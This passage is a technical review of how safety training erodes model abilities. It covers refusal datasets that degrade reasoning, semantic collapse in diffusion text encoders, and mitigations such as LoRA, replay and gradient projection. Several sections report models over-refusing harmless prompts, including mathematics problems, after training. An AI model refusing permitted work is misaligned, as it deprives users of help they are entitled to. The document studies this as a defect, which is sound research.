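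A simple theory helps explain why training a model on its own outputs can still cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues represent a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old skills and one for the new task. Imitating examples of the new task shifts probability from the old curve to the new one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a similar mixture, imitating only new examples eventually leaves no probability on the old curve. Mixing in old examples preserves the old curve's probability in proportion to their share of the data. In this theory, leaving out old examples causes the forgetting, whether or not the model wrote the new ones. Language models are far more complicated than these mixtures, so the theory is only suggestive.

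Later studies also disagree about KL divergence. *GFT* (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that SFT produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger $\text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ than an SFT model and still kept more of its earlier ability. The paper attributes this to the model's internal circuits, since it preserved about 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. The study tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. It also measured KL divergence on the old tasks rather than the new one, so the result doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*.

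### Brief thinking and fixed wording

DirectRefusal differs in style from a reasoning model's normal output, and its thoughts are also extremely short and all identical. Training on them might teach the model to think briefly on mathematics too, without erasing any mathematical knowledge.

A return to answering without long thought doesn't fully explain the scores, because after DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored 8 points lower than it had as a chat model, before its reasoning training. Some of the wrong answers may be refusals. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal often repeated its fixed refusal sentence when given harmless prompts, and they attribute the low similarity scores on MATH500 to the same behavior. If they are right, part of the measured reasoning loss is over-refusal on mathematics problems.

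The rewriting experiment suggests that fixed wording does more harm than brevity. In the example Xie and colleagues give, the rewritten thought is still one short sentence, "For safety, I must not answer this question." Yet accuracy was 30 points higher with the rewritten data than with the original. If most rewritten thoughts are similarly short, brief thinking can't account for most of the loss. But rewriting also replaced one sentence repeated 1,000 times with more varied sentences, so the gain may come more from variety than from using the model's own words.

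Results on the other two datasets suggest the same thing. R1-ACT's harmful examples also end with a fixed phrase, and rewriting that dataset raised accuracy by 21 points. STAR-1 already has long, varied reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and rewriting it raised accuracy by only 3 points. The large gains therefore came from the two datasets with fixed wording. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare varied short refusals from another model with a single refusal from the target model repeated 1,000 times.

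Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of leaving out the reasoning. They had models write their own refusals by telling them that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, and they also collected the models' normal answers to harmless prompts. When they removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 44.0% to 42.0% on a small Qwen model. Refusals without reasoning can therefore lower accuracy even when the model writes them itself, but by far less than DirectRefusal did in the earlier experiments.

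### Aggressive training settings

Huang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over five passes through the data. Their learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, was $5\times10^{-5}$. Xie and colleagues used the same settings in their main experiments. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

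Gentler training, such as with LoRA, considerably reduces the damage. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train seven smaller models on DirectRefusal. None lost more than 5 points of reasoning accuracy, and one gained 2. Six of the seven refused at least 32% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so they had clearly learned to refuse. Qwen3-1.7B refused 62% of these prompts but lost only 1 point on reasoning. However, the models were generally less safe than those in the earlier experiments, which may also explain some of the difference in reasoning loss.

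Xie and colleagues also tried a version of LoRA with a lower learning rate and rewritten DirectRefusal data. The model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts, and its reasoning accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. This suggests that the settings, rather than the rewritten data, caused the 9-point loss in the main experiment. These results can't be usefully compared with those for the original data, because the model trained on the original data scored the same as the untrained model on three of the four safety benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth. Either it learned almost nothing or some of the published scores are wrong.

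Research on fine-tuning in general also finds that the learning rate matters, but disagrees about how much:

- *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that SFT always reduced general ability, but less at lower rates.
- Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but also kept the model from learning the new task as well, even with more passes through the data.
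- *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that well-chosen settings give similar gains with little or no forgetting.
- *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that high rates can be destructive, but that models also lose earlier abilities at rates where they learn something useful.

*Tune for Retention* also found that most of the loss appeared on tests that require the model to write an answer, such as mathematics and coding. This fits the idea that fine-tuning often changes how a model responds more than what it knows. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt recovered apparently forgotten abilities. Testing safety-trained models with such prompts would help show whether a poor answer comes from lost knowledge or from a change in how the model responds.

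### Foreign style or a weak teacher?

If data from another model cause more forgetting, this could be because the other model is worse rather than because it is different. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that student models lost more general ability when trained on safety reasoning from smaller, weaker models.

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the two explanations. They used the same method to generate safety data from two models of similar size but different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Then they trained each model on the other's data. Qwen lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the DeepSeek model's data, compared with 0.5 points when trained on its own.

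Lower-quality answers in the training data probably explain part of Qwen's loss, since the DeepSeek model that wrote them averages 53.8% on reasoning, compared with Qwen's 64.9%. SafeChain, which pairs the same prompts with answers from a much larger DeepSeek model, supports this explanation, because Qwen lost only 4 points after training on it. But training on the smaller DeepSeek model's answers left Qwen at about 42%, well below the model it was imitating. The smaller DeepSeek model also got worse at reasoning after training on data from Qwen, the stronger model. A weak teacher can't explain that result, so it is the best evidence here that a mismatch can do damage by itself.

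Mismatched data doesn't always cause forgetting, however. Lee and colleagues also measured each dataset's perplexity under Qwen3-1.7B before training, and STAR-1 was much less predictable to the model than its own data, with a perplexity of 7.35 compared with 1.55. Yet after training on STAR-1, the model averaged 65.0% on reasoning, about the same as before. Training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 or SafeChain even raised its average, by 2.5 and 2.6 points respectively.

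## What changes in the text encoder

DES, AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP change only the text encoder of an image model and leave the denoiser unchanged, so any damage they do must reach the image through the encoder's output vectors. Yousaf and colleagues compared these vectors before and after safety training and found that those for harmless prompts had moved closer together and that many had different nearest neighbours. They call this combination "semantic collapse", and it may explain why training against nudity can cause mistakes about food.

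### How a prompt becomes vectors

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 splits a prompt into tokens and pads the list to a fixed length. It outputs one vector of 768 numbers for each of 77 positions. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) uses the same dimensions for its safety method. Each vector also reflects the earlier words, so the vector for "dogs" is slightly different in "two dogs" and "three dogs".

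The denoiser receives the prompt only as the text encoder's vectors. If two prompts asking for different numbers of dogs produced identical vectors, it would turn the same starting noise into the same image. For it to draw the right number, the vectors must differ enough to affect its calculations, and in a direction it learned to interpret during pretraining. CLIP is already poor at counting, so this difference is probably small, and a modest shift in the vectors could outweigh it. The denoiser is frozen, so it can't adapt to the new vectors.

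### Why harmless prompts move too

Ahn and Jung (2025) introduced DES in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*. For each unsafe prompt, they search a set of safe prompts for the one with the least similar vector, then subtract the direction of the word "nudity" from that vector. Training moves the unsafe prompt's vector towards the result. They chose distant targets because they assumed that a larger displacement protects better against attacks.

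The same weights process every prompt, so this pull also affects harmless ones. A simplified encoder with a single layer shows how. Suppose the layer multiplies a prompt's features $x$ by a matrix $W$. To push the output for an unsafe prompt $x_u$ in the direction $d$, gradient descent adds $\eta\,d\,x_u^\top$ to $W$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output for a harmless prompt $x_h$ then changes by

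$$\Delta W x_h = \eta\,(x_u\cdot x_h)\,d$$

The harmless prompt's embedding moves in the same direction as the unsafe one's, in proportion to the features the two prompts share. Training that shifts "a naked man" would also shift "a man" by much of the same amount, and would shift a prompt about vases less. This is only a rough guide, because the real encoder has many nonlinear layers.

Adding the same vector to two others tends to reduce the angle between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (0, 0, 1) to both gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are 60 degrees apart.

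### Measuring the collapse

The first of Yousaf and colleagues' two measures is embedding spread. Each of $B$ harmless prompts gets a vector $z^{(i)}$ of length 1, and $\bar z$ is the average of these vectors. The spread is the average squared distance from $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|z^{(i)}-\bar z\big\|_2^2$$

For vectors of length 1, the spread equals $1-\|\bar z\|^2$, where $\bar z$ is their average. Two vectors at 90 degrees have an average of length 0.71, so their spread is 0.5. At 60 degrees, the average has length 0.87 and the spread is 0.25.

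The spread ratio $R_s = S_\theta/S_0$ is the spread after safety training divided by the base model's spread. In the example it is 0.5. The average cosine distance between prompts (one minus the cosine of the angle) changes by the same factor, so a ratio of 0.80 means this distance shrank by a fifth.

The second measure compares each prompt's $K$ nearest neighbours before and after training. If $N_i^{0}$ and $N_i^{\theta}$ are the two sets of neighbours, their overlap is

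$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^{0}\cap N_i^{\theta}|}{|N_i^{0}\cup N_i^{\theta}|}$$

Suppose the prompt "three golden retrievers" has five nearest neighbours, including "three dogs" and "two golden retrievers". If a prompt about a cat displaces one of the five, the old and new sets share four of six distinct prompts, and the overlap is 0.67. If only three of the original neighbours remain, the overlap is 0.43.

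Neither measure is a complete test of the encoder. If training rotated all the vectors together, the spread ratio and the overlap would both equal 1, but the frozen denoiser would receive vectors it was never trained to use.

### How well the collapse predicts the damage

| Model | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 76.3 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
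| AdvUnlearn | 0.72 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

AdvUnlearn contracted the space more than DES and lost nearly three times as many TIFA points. Yousaf and colleagues report the same trend for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. Neighbour overlap is less informative here because it is almost the same for both models in the table.

They also compared TIFA's question categories within DES. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss, 13.0 points. Across categories, TIFA loss correlated with the spread ratio at −0.86 and with neighbour overlap at −0.90, so categories that contracted more or changed more neighbours generally lost more accuracy.

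These correlations are high, but TIFA has only eleven categories, and food's loss is well above the next largest, 9.1 points for materials. One or two categories therefore strongly influence the result. The category analysis also covers only one method. AdvUnlearn lost 19 points on counting, compared with 4 for DES, and the paper doesn't show whether AdvUnlearn's prompts about numbers contracted unusually far.

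An encoder that has moved further from its original state will probably show less spread, less overlap and lower accuracy all at once, so the correlations can't establish which of these changes made the denoiser fail.

They also don't explain why food is affected most. The safe prompts used in training may be counterparts of sexual prompts and seldom mention food, so the term that protects harmless prompts would rarely cover it. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have counted the topics in those prompts.

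### Why matching each prompt separately isn't enough

DES already had a term to protect harmless prompts, and most similar methods have one too. In its basic form, this point-wise loss compares each prompt's new vector $T_\theta(p_i)$ with its original vector $T_0(p_i)$:

$$L_{\text{util}} = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big)$$

If this loss reached zero for every prompt, the vectors would not move. In practice, it competes with the safety loss and covers only the training prompts, so the vectors still move somewhat. The loss also doesn't distinguish harmful movement from harmless movement. Suppose the vectors for "two dogs" and "three dogs" start 20 degrees apart. If each moves 10 degrees towards the other, they coincide and the denoiser can no longer distinguish the prompts. If both move 10 degrees in the same direction, they stay 20 degrees apart. The point-wise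 loss is 0.015 in both cases.

Yousaf and colleagues' remedy is SAGE, short for Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization. It keeps the losses from DES and adds two terms. The first penalizes any loss of spread:

$$L_{\text{ESP}} = \max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta)$$

Increases in the spread are still not penalized. A version that penalized changes in both directions did worse in a smaller test, with 2.4% of attacks succeeding instead of 1.1% and a CLIPScore of 25.9 instead of 26.4.

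The second term protects local structure. For each harmless prompt, SAGE finds the 15 most similar prompts in the training batch according to the original encoder, and collects the cosine similarities of these pairs. With $c_0(i,j)$ for the original similarities and $c_\theta(i,j)$ for the new ones, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the set of pairs $\mathcal{K}$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{LSA}} = 1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{K}} c_\theta(i,j)\,c_0(i,j)$$

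This term is one minus the correlation between the old and new similarities. If "three dogs" was closer to "two dogs" than to "three cats", the term rewards the encoder for keeping it that way. Because correlation rescales the similarities, the term would not penalize a contraction that shrank all the differences between them by the same factor, which is one reason to include the spread term as well.

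Restoring the old structure can also restore the old associations with nudity. SAGE therefore adds the original "nudity" vector to each new vector before calculating $c_\theta$. Without this step, average attack success in the smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and success for the Ring-A-Bell attack rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

### What SAGE shows about the diagnosis

SAGE is a better test of the diagnosis than the correlations are, because it changes the geometry while keeping the rest of DES much the same. The final model has a spread ratio of 0.96 and a neighbour overlap of 0.63. It recovered most of what DES lost:

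| Training | Attacks and unsafe prompts that produced nudity | CLIPScore × 100 | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| DES + spread term | 1.1% | 26.2 | 74.5 |
| DES + structure term | 1.7% | 26.2 | 76.0 |
| SAGE (both terms) | 1.2% | 26.4 | 75.4 |

The structure term alone brought TIFA almost back to the base model's score. Adding the spread term lowered TIFA by 0.6 points and made the model slightly safer. This suggests that the relationships between similar prompts matter more than the overall spread. The ablation doesn't include the spread of the vectors from the model trained with only the structure term, which would help settle the question. If those vectors were still contracted, contraction by itself would do little harm.

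The safety differences between the last four rows may be due to chance. When Yousaf and colleagues varied the number of neighbours in the structure term from 5 to 100, average attack success varied between 1.1% and 4.1% with no clear pattern. They chose 15 because it gave the best balance on prompts drawn from the evaluation sets, so the 1.2% for SAGE may also be slightly too low.

A simpler explanation for SAGE's success is that its extra terms keep the encoder closer to the original overall. A version of DES with a heavier point-wise loss, tuned to be equally safe, would test this, but the paper doesn't include one. The results do show that DES lost more ability than its level of safety required.

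SAGE still does some damage. On TIFA, its largest loss is in counting, where the score falls from 63.6 to 61.1. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, it scores 53.0, well above DES but 3.1 points below the base model. The method also works less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 12.2% of attacks and unsafe prompts still produce nudity and accuracy on food questions falls by 6.5 points. Keeping the geometry intact seems to be harder on that model, or to help less.

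### Damage from editing the denoiser

Semantic collapse can't explain the damage from methods that don't change the text encoder. MACE fine-tunes the denoiser's cross-attention layers, so the encoder's spread ratio and neighbour overlap both stay at 1, yet the model's TIFA score fell by 18%. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't apply to such methods.

Disturbed cross-attention is a plausible alternative. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased everyday objects from Stable Diffusion and mapped which parts of the image each word affected. In one example, they erased "bench" and then prompted the model for a wooden bench and a bird. The attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

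One test of whether attributes leak to the wrong object used prompts that gave an attribute to an erased object and none to a second object. In the original model's images, the second object wrongly had the attribute 35% of the time, according to CLIP. After erasure, the figure was between 52% and 61%, depending on the method. Five of the six methods edit the denoiser. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, trains the text encoder and had a rate of 60%, so training the encoder can also cause this leakage.

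This experiment is only indirect evidence about harmless prompts. Every prompt in the leakage test named the erased object, and once the bench is erased, "wooden" has no other object to describe. A harmless prompt, such as one for a green banana and a brown dog, contains no erased object. Saha and colleagues also found damage to other concepts, and it was worse for those closest to the erased one. After they erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The single-layer calculation predicts this pattern, and it applies fairly directly to methods such as UCE, which edit the matrices that cross-attention applies to the prompt vectors.

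### Is the encoder the better part to train?

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, argue for training the text encoder rather than the denoiser, because changes to the denoiser make it hard to separate the effects on safe and unsafe prompts. Training the encoder, they say, can change the vectors of unsafe prompts substantially and those of safe prompts very little. Their method pushes each unsafe prompt's vector towards a right angle with its original vector. For safe prompts, it uses a point-wise loss based on Euclidean distance. They trained on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts.

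SafeText removed at least 98% of the detected nudity in every test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper measured image quality with FID and LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of an image-recognition network. It compared each model's images with the original model's, using the same prompts and starting noise. A lower LPIPS means the images are more similar. On COCO captions, SafeText had an LPIPS of 0.22, while six other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.64.

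This is good evidence that SafeText changes harmless images less than the other methods do, but weaker evidence on whether those images match their prompts. LPIPS can be poor for a picture that still shows the three dogs requested but in new poses, and good for a picture that has lost a small third dog in the background. Hu and colleagues did not test counting, colours or positions, and their protection for safe prompts is the point-wise kind that proved insufficient in DES.

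Some of the comparisons also favour SafeText. One of the six methods is Stable Diffusion 2.1, a separately trained model that would generate different images from the same noise anyway. Two others ran at their strongest safety settings. The only other encoder-based method, AdvUnlearn, scored 0.51 on COCO, about the same as the denoiser-based ESD (0.50) and MACE (0.52). SafeText's advantage therefore seems to come more from its particular loss and settings than from training the encoder.

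Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made a more direct comparison by applying the same loss to either the text encoder or the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this with ESD's loss alone and then with AdvUnlearn, which adds training against adversarial prompts and a term that preserves the denoiser's predictions for harmless prompts.

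| Method | Part trained | Successful attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Training the text encoder with ESD's loss alone ruined the images, so changing the encoder isn't inherently less damaging. The encoder version also blocked far more attacks than the other ESD model. The two AdvUnlearn models are easier to compare because their image quality was about the same by FID, and the encoder version was much safer.

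However, FID did not reflect a large loss of compositional ability in that encoder version. In the comparison by Komaei Koma and colleagues, some denoiser edits, such as ACE, did far less damage than AdvUnlearn, while others, such as SalUn, did more. Which part of the model is edited evidently matters less than how the method treats harmless prompts.

AdvUnlearn's training data are a likely reason for its uneven losses. Its retention term used 243 prompts, all of the form "a photo of" followed by a single object, and the model kept its ability to generate single objects but not pairs.

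## Limiting forgetting by restricting the update

Most safeguards against forgetting, like AdvUnlearn's retention prompts, protect only what they cover. They restrict training through the data, the weights, the direction of the update or the part of the image that may change. Developers can also partly undo the training afterwards by averaging weights, or move some of the safety data into pretraining.

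### Replaying older examples

Replay mixes examples of earlier skills into the new training data, so that the loss rises if the model gets worse at them. Developers often don't have a model's original training data, so they usually substitute a public collection of general questions and answers. AlignGuard's second loss term works similarly to replay.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three language models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) paired with safe answers. In some runs they added 12,000 general examples from the OpenOrca collection, and in others they used LoRA with the safety data alone.

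| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU (knowledge) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| All weights, with replay | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, with replay | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
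| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| All weights, safety data | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| All weights, with replay | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Replay restored the MMLU scores of Llama and Mistral but lost much of the safety gain. With replay, Llama was barely safer on this test than before training, although it improved on two other jailbreak tests. Without replay, the two models' MMLU scores were 9.3% and 6.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so they had mostly stopped giving usable answers. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they also found many refusals of harmless requests. Much of the recovery therefore probably came from the models answering again rather than from regaining lost knowledge.

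On Qwen, replay recovered only 1 of the 11 points lost in mathematics, perhaps because OpenOrca is a poor substitute for the data Qwen learned mathematics from. The amount of replay is also hard to choose. When Mou and colleagues varied it from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, more replay preserved more ability but made the models less safe.

Poorly chosen replay data can worsen forgetting. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples, after which it scored 34.2% on GPQA, a science benchmark. Adding 10,000 general examples lowered the score to 23.6% and raised the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

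### Penalties on changes to the weights

A developer without any old data can penalize the model for moving away from its old weights $\theta^*$. The L2 penalty treats every weight alike, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each weight's penalty by an estimate of its importance, $F_i$:

$$L_{\text{L2}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2, \qquad L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

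$F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures the importance of weight $i$ by how strongly the model's predictions on old data change when the weight changes slightly. If two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1 and both move by 0.1, EWC penalizes the first move 100 times as much, while L2 penalizes both equally. L2 needs only a copy of the old weights, but it also penalizes harmless changes. EWC needs old data to estimate the importances, and it leaves abilities missing from those data largely unprotected.

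Other methods train only some of the weights. Half fine-tuning (HFT) freezes a random half of them for each task, and MoFO updates only those with the largest recent gradients. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

Huang and colleagues compared ten such methods, including plain fine-tuning, in T2I-ConBench, but none of the tasks involved safety. They trained PixArt-α, an image model with a transformer denoiser, separately on two sequences of tasks. The first taught it four particular objects (two dogs, a cat and a sneaker) from photographs. The second taught it natural subjects such as quokkas, then human poses, from images generated by FLUX. They measured retained quality by FID on COCO and by performance on the complex prompts of T2I-CompBench.

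| Method | FID after objects | Complex prompts after objects | FID after nature and poses | Complex prompts after nature and poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.3 | 0.338 | 26.3 | 0.338 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.8 | 0.332 | 30.0 | 0.338 |
| Replay | 20.8 | 0.334 | 29.7 | 0.351 |
| L2 | 20.6 | 0.342 | 27.1 | 0.343 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 0.340 | 29.8 | 0.341 |
| HFT | 20.9 | 0.336 | 28.9 | 0.344 |
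| MoFO | 19.3 | 0.330 | 29.8 | 0.342 |
| LoRA, one for all tasks | 22.0 | 0.349 | 28.5 | 0.343 |
| LoRA, a new one per task | 22.0 | 0.339 | 28.3 | 0.352 |
| O-LoRA | 22.6 | 0.336 | 26.5 | 0.341 |
| C-LoRA | 23.2 | 0.341 | 26.2 | 0.341 |

(O-LoRA keeps the additions for different tasks at right angles, and C-LoRA penalizes conflicts with earlier ones.)

These results provide little evidence on how to protect composition, because even plain fine-tuning lost less than 2% on complex prompts. The FID changes probably reflect the style of the training images more than forgetting, since FID improved for every method after training on photographs and worsened for nearly all after training on generated images.

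C-LoRA and O-LoRA kept FID closest to the base model's in both sequences, but they sometimes learned too little. In a longer sequence, where the objects came after nature and poses, plain fine-tuning scored 0.23 for similarity to the new objects, while O-LoRA scored 0.01 and C-LoRA 0.03. The equivalent failure in safety training would be a model that keeps its abilities but stays unsafe.

Replay stored 10% of the data from each completed task, which reduced forgetting of earlier objects from 0.87 to 0.14. It stored nothing from pretraining, so its FID after nature and poses was about the same as with plain fine-tuning. In the longer sequence, replaying the larger nature and pose datasets kept the model from learning the objects at all. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method was best at everything.

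### LoRA in safety training

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used DirectRefusal, the dataset of short refusals that caused large reasoning losses in Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiment. Full fine-tuning again made the models safe but hurt their reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about equally safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on competition mathematics and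 coding, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

Some of the loss that LoRA avoided was over-refusal. The coding benchmark normally inserts an opening line into each answer, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. They used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but that doesn't guarantee the weights moved equally far, so LoRA may also have helped simply by changing them less.

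Their theory explains the result through the number of directions each skill needs. Refusing may need very few, whereas full fine-tuning of the 14-billion model spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. In a simplified linear model, under certain assumptions, the damage to the old skill is at most about

$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{safety}}}{D}$$

Here $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the rank the safety task needs, $D$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread over, and $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero. At rank 4, when the safety task needs only rank 1, the bound is 2.5% of $C$ for $D=118.5$ but 19% for $D=15.5$. Reasoning plausibly has a large $D$.

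The theory predicts that LoRA protects simpler skills less well. Consistent with this, LoRA failed to give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model tested on simple language tasks. But it worked well in the experiments of Mou and colleagues, whose models weren't reasoning models either. Those models were larger and were given harder tests, so the two results don't show whether the theory is right.

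Mou and colleagues offer a related explanation, that LoRA's safety update is largely at right angles to the directions the model already uses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA's update overlaps less with those directions than full fine-tuning's does, but the difference was sometimes small. When they reduced the overlap further, the benefits were inconsistent.

LoRA doesn't always protect the model from forgetting. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.3% on the instruction-following test IFEval before safety training. SFT lowered the score to 57.3% with full training and 51.4% with LoRA. SFT followed by DPO lowered it to 51.9% with full training and 29.4% with LoRA. LoRA's rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move. LoRA needs no old data and uses less memory than full training, but it has no way to protect a particular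 ability.

### Removing ability directions from the gradient

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), the method proposed by Sun and colleagues, does let a developer choose which abilities to protect. It has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of examples for each ability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each set. These gradients are the directions in which the abilities are most sensitive.
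3. Remove from the safety gradient everything that lies along those directions, and update the weights with what is left.
4. Recalculate the ability directions every few steps, because they change as the model does.

If the columns of $U$ are the ability directions, adjusted to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, then the projected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

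Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the ability direction is (1, 0). The overlap is 3, so OGPSA subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by (0, −0.04). To first order, ability is unchanged because the first weight doesn't move, and the safety loss falls by 64% as much as it would have with the full step.

OGPSA removes the overlap even when keeping it would lower the ability loss. For example, if the gradient of that loss is (1, 0), the ordinary safety step would lower the loss by 0.03, and the projection removes this improvement.

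"To first order" means the guarantee holds only for very small steps. Suppose the ability loss is $w_1+10w_2^2$ and both weights start at zero. Its gradient there is (1, 0), as in the example, but the step to (0, −0.04) raises the loss by 0.016. If the safety gradient stayed the same and OGPSA never recalculated the ability direction, 25 such steps would raise the loss by 10. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, could also turn the projected update back towards the protected direction.

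The experiments confirm that outdated directions are a problem. DPO lowered Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. With OGPSA, the score was 3.35% when the method recalculated the directions every five steps, but only 1.50% when it never recalculated them.

The guarantee also covers only the loss on the chosen examples. Sun and colleagues used one set of examples for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. The SimpleQA score recovered only to 1.94% with the helpfulness set alone. It reached 3.17% with the truthfulness set alone, but the IFEval score was lower than with both sets.

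The next table compares OGPSA with other safeguards when Qwen2.5-7B was trained for safety with SFT. StrongREJECT measures safety, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 34.2 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
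| SFT + replay | 70.4 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 69.9 | 75.4 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 32.8 | 71.5 | 69.8 |
| SFT + weight averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 34.0 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| SFT + OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 34.7 | 73.2 | 69.7 |

OGPSA recovered most of the lost instruction-following, with a loss of only 3 points of safety. It recovered almost nothing on AdvGLUE, which neither reference set was designed to protect. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered only 3 of the 10 points lost on IFEval. In Qwen's longer training with SFT and then DPO, OGPSA raised IFEval from 51.9% to 64.0% but lowered MMLU from 72.1% to 70.6%.

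The paper's main measure, the average gain over ten benchmarks, is less convincing than these individual scores. For Qwen after SFT, OGPSA raised this average from 33.9% to 39.1%. But the measure averages percentage changes, so plain SFT's drop on SimpleQA from 3.33% to 0.79% counts as a loss of 76%. Without SimpleQA, plain SFT would have the higher average, at 46.2% against 42.5% for OGPSA. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual benchmarks.

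OGPSA needs 100 to 200 examples per ability and about 60% more training time than plain SFT. A developer also has to think of every ability worth protecting. An image model might need separate sets of examples for counting, colours and positions, but Sun and colleagues tested only language models.

### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) protects what the model computes on general data instead of its loss. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine this idea with GRPO. Before training, they run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the vectors that enter each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. A layer with weights $W$ turns these into $WK$. If training adds a change $\Delta$ with $\Delta K=0$, then

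$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

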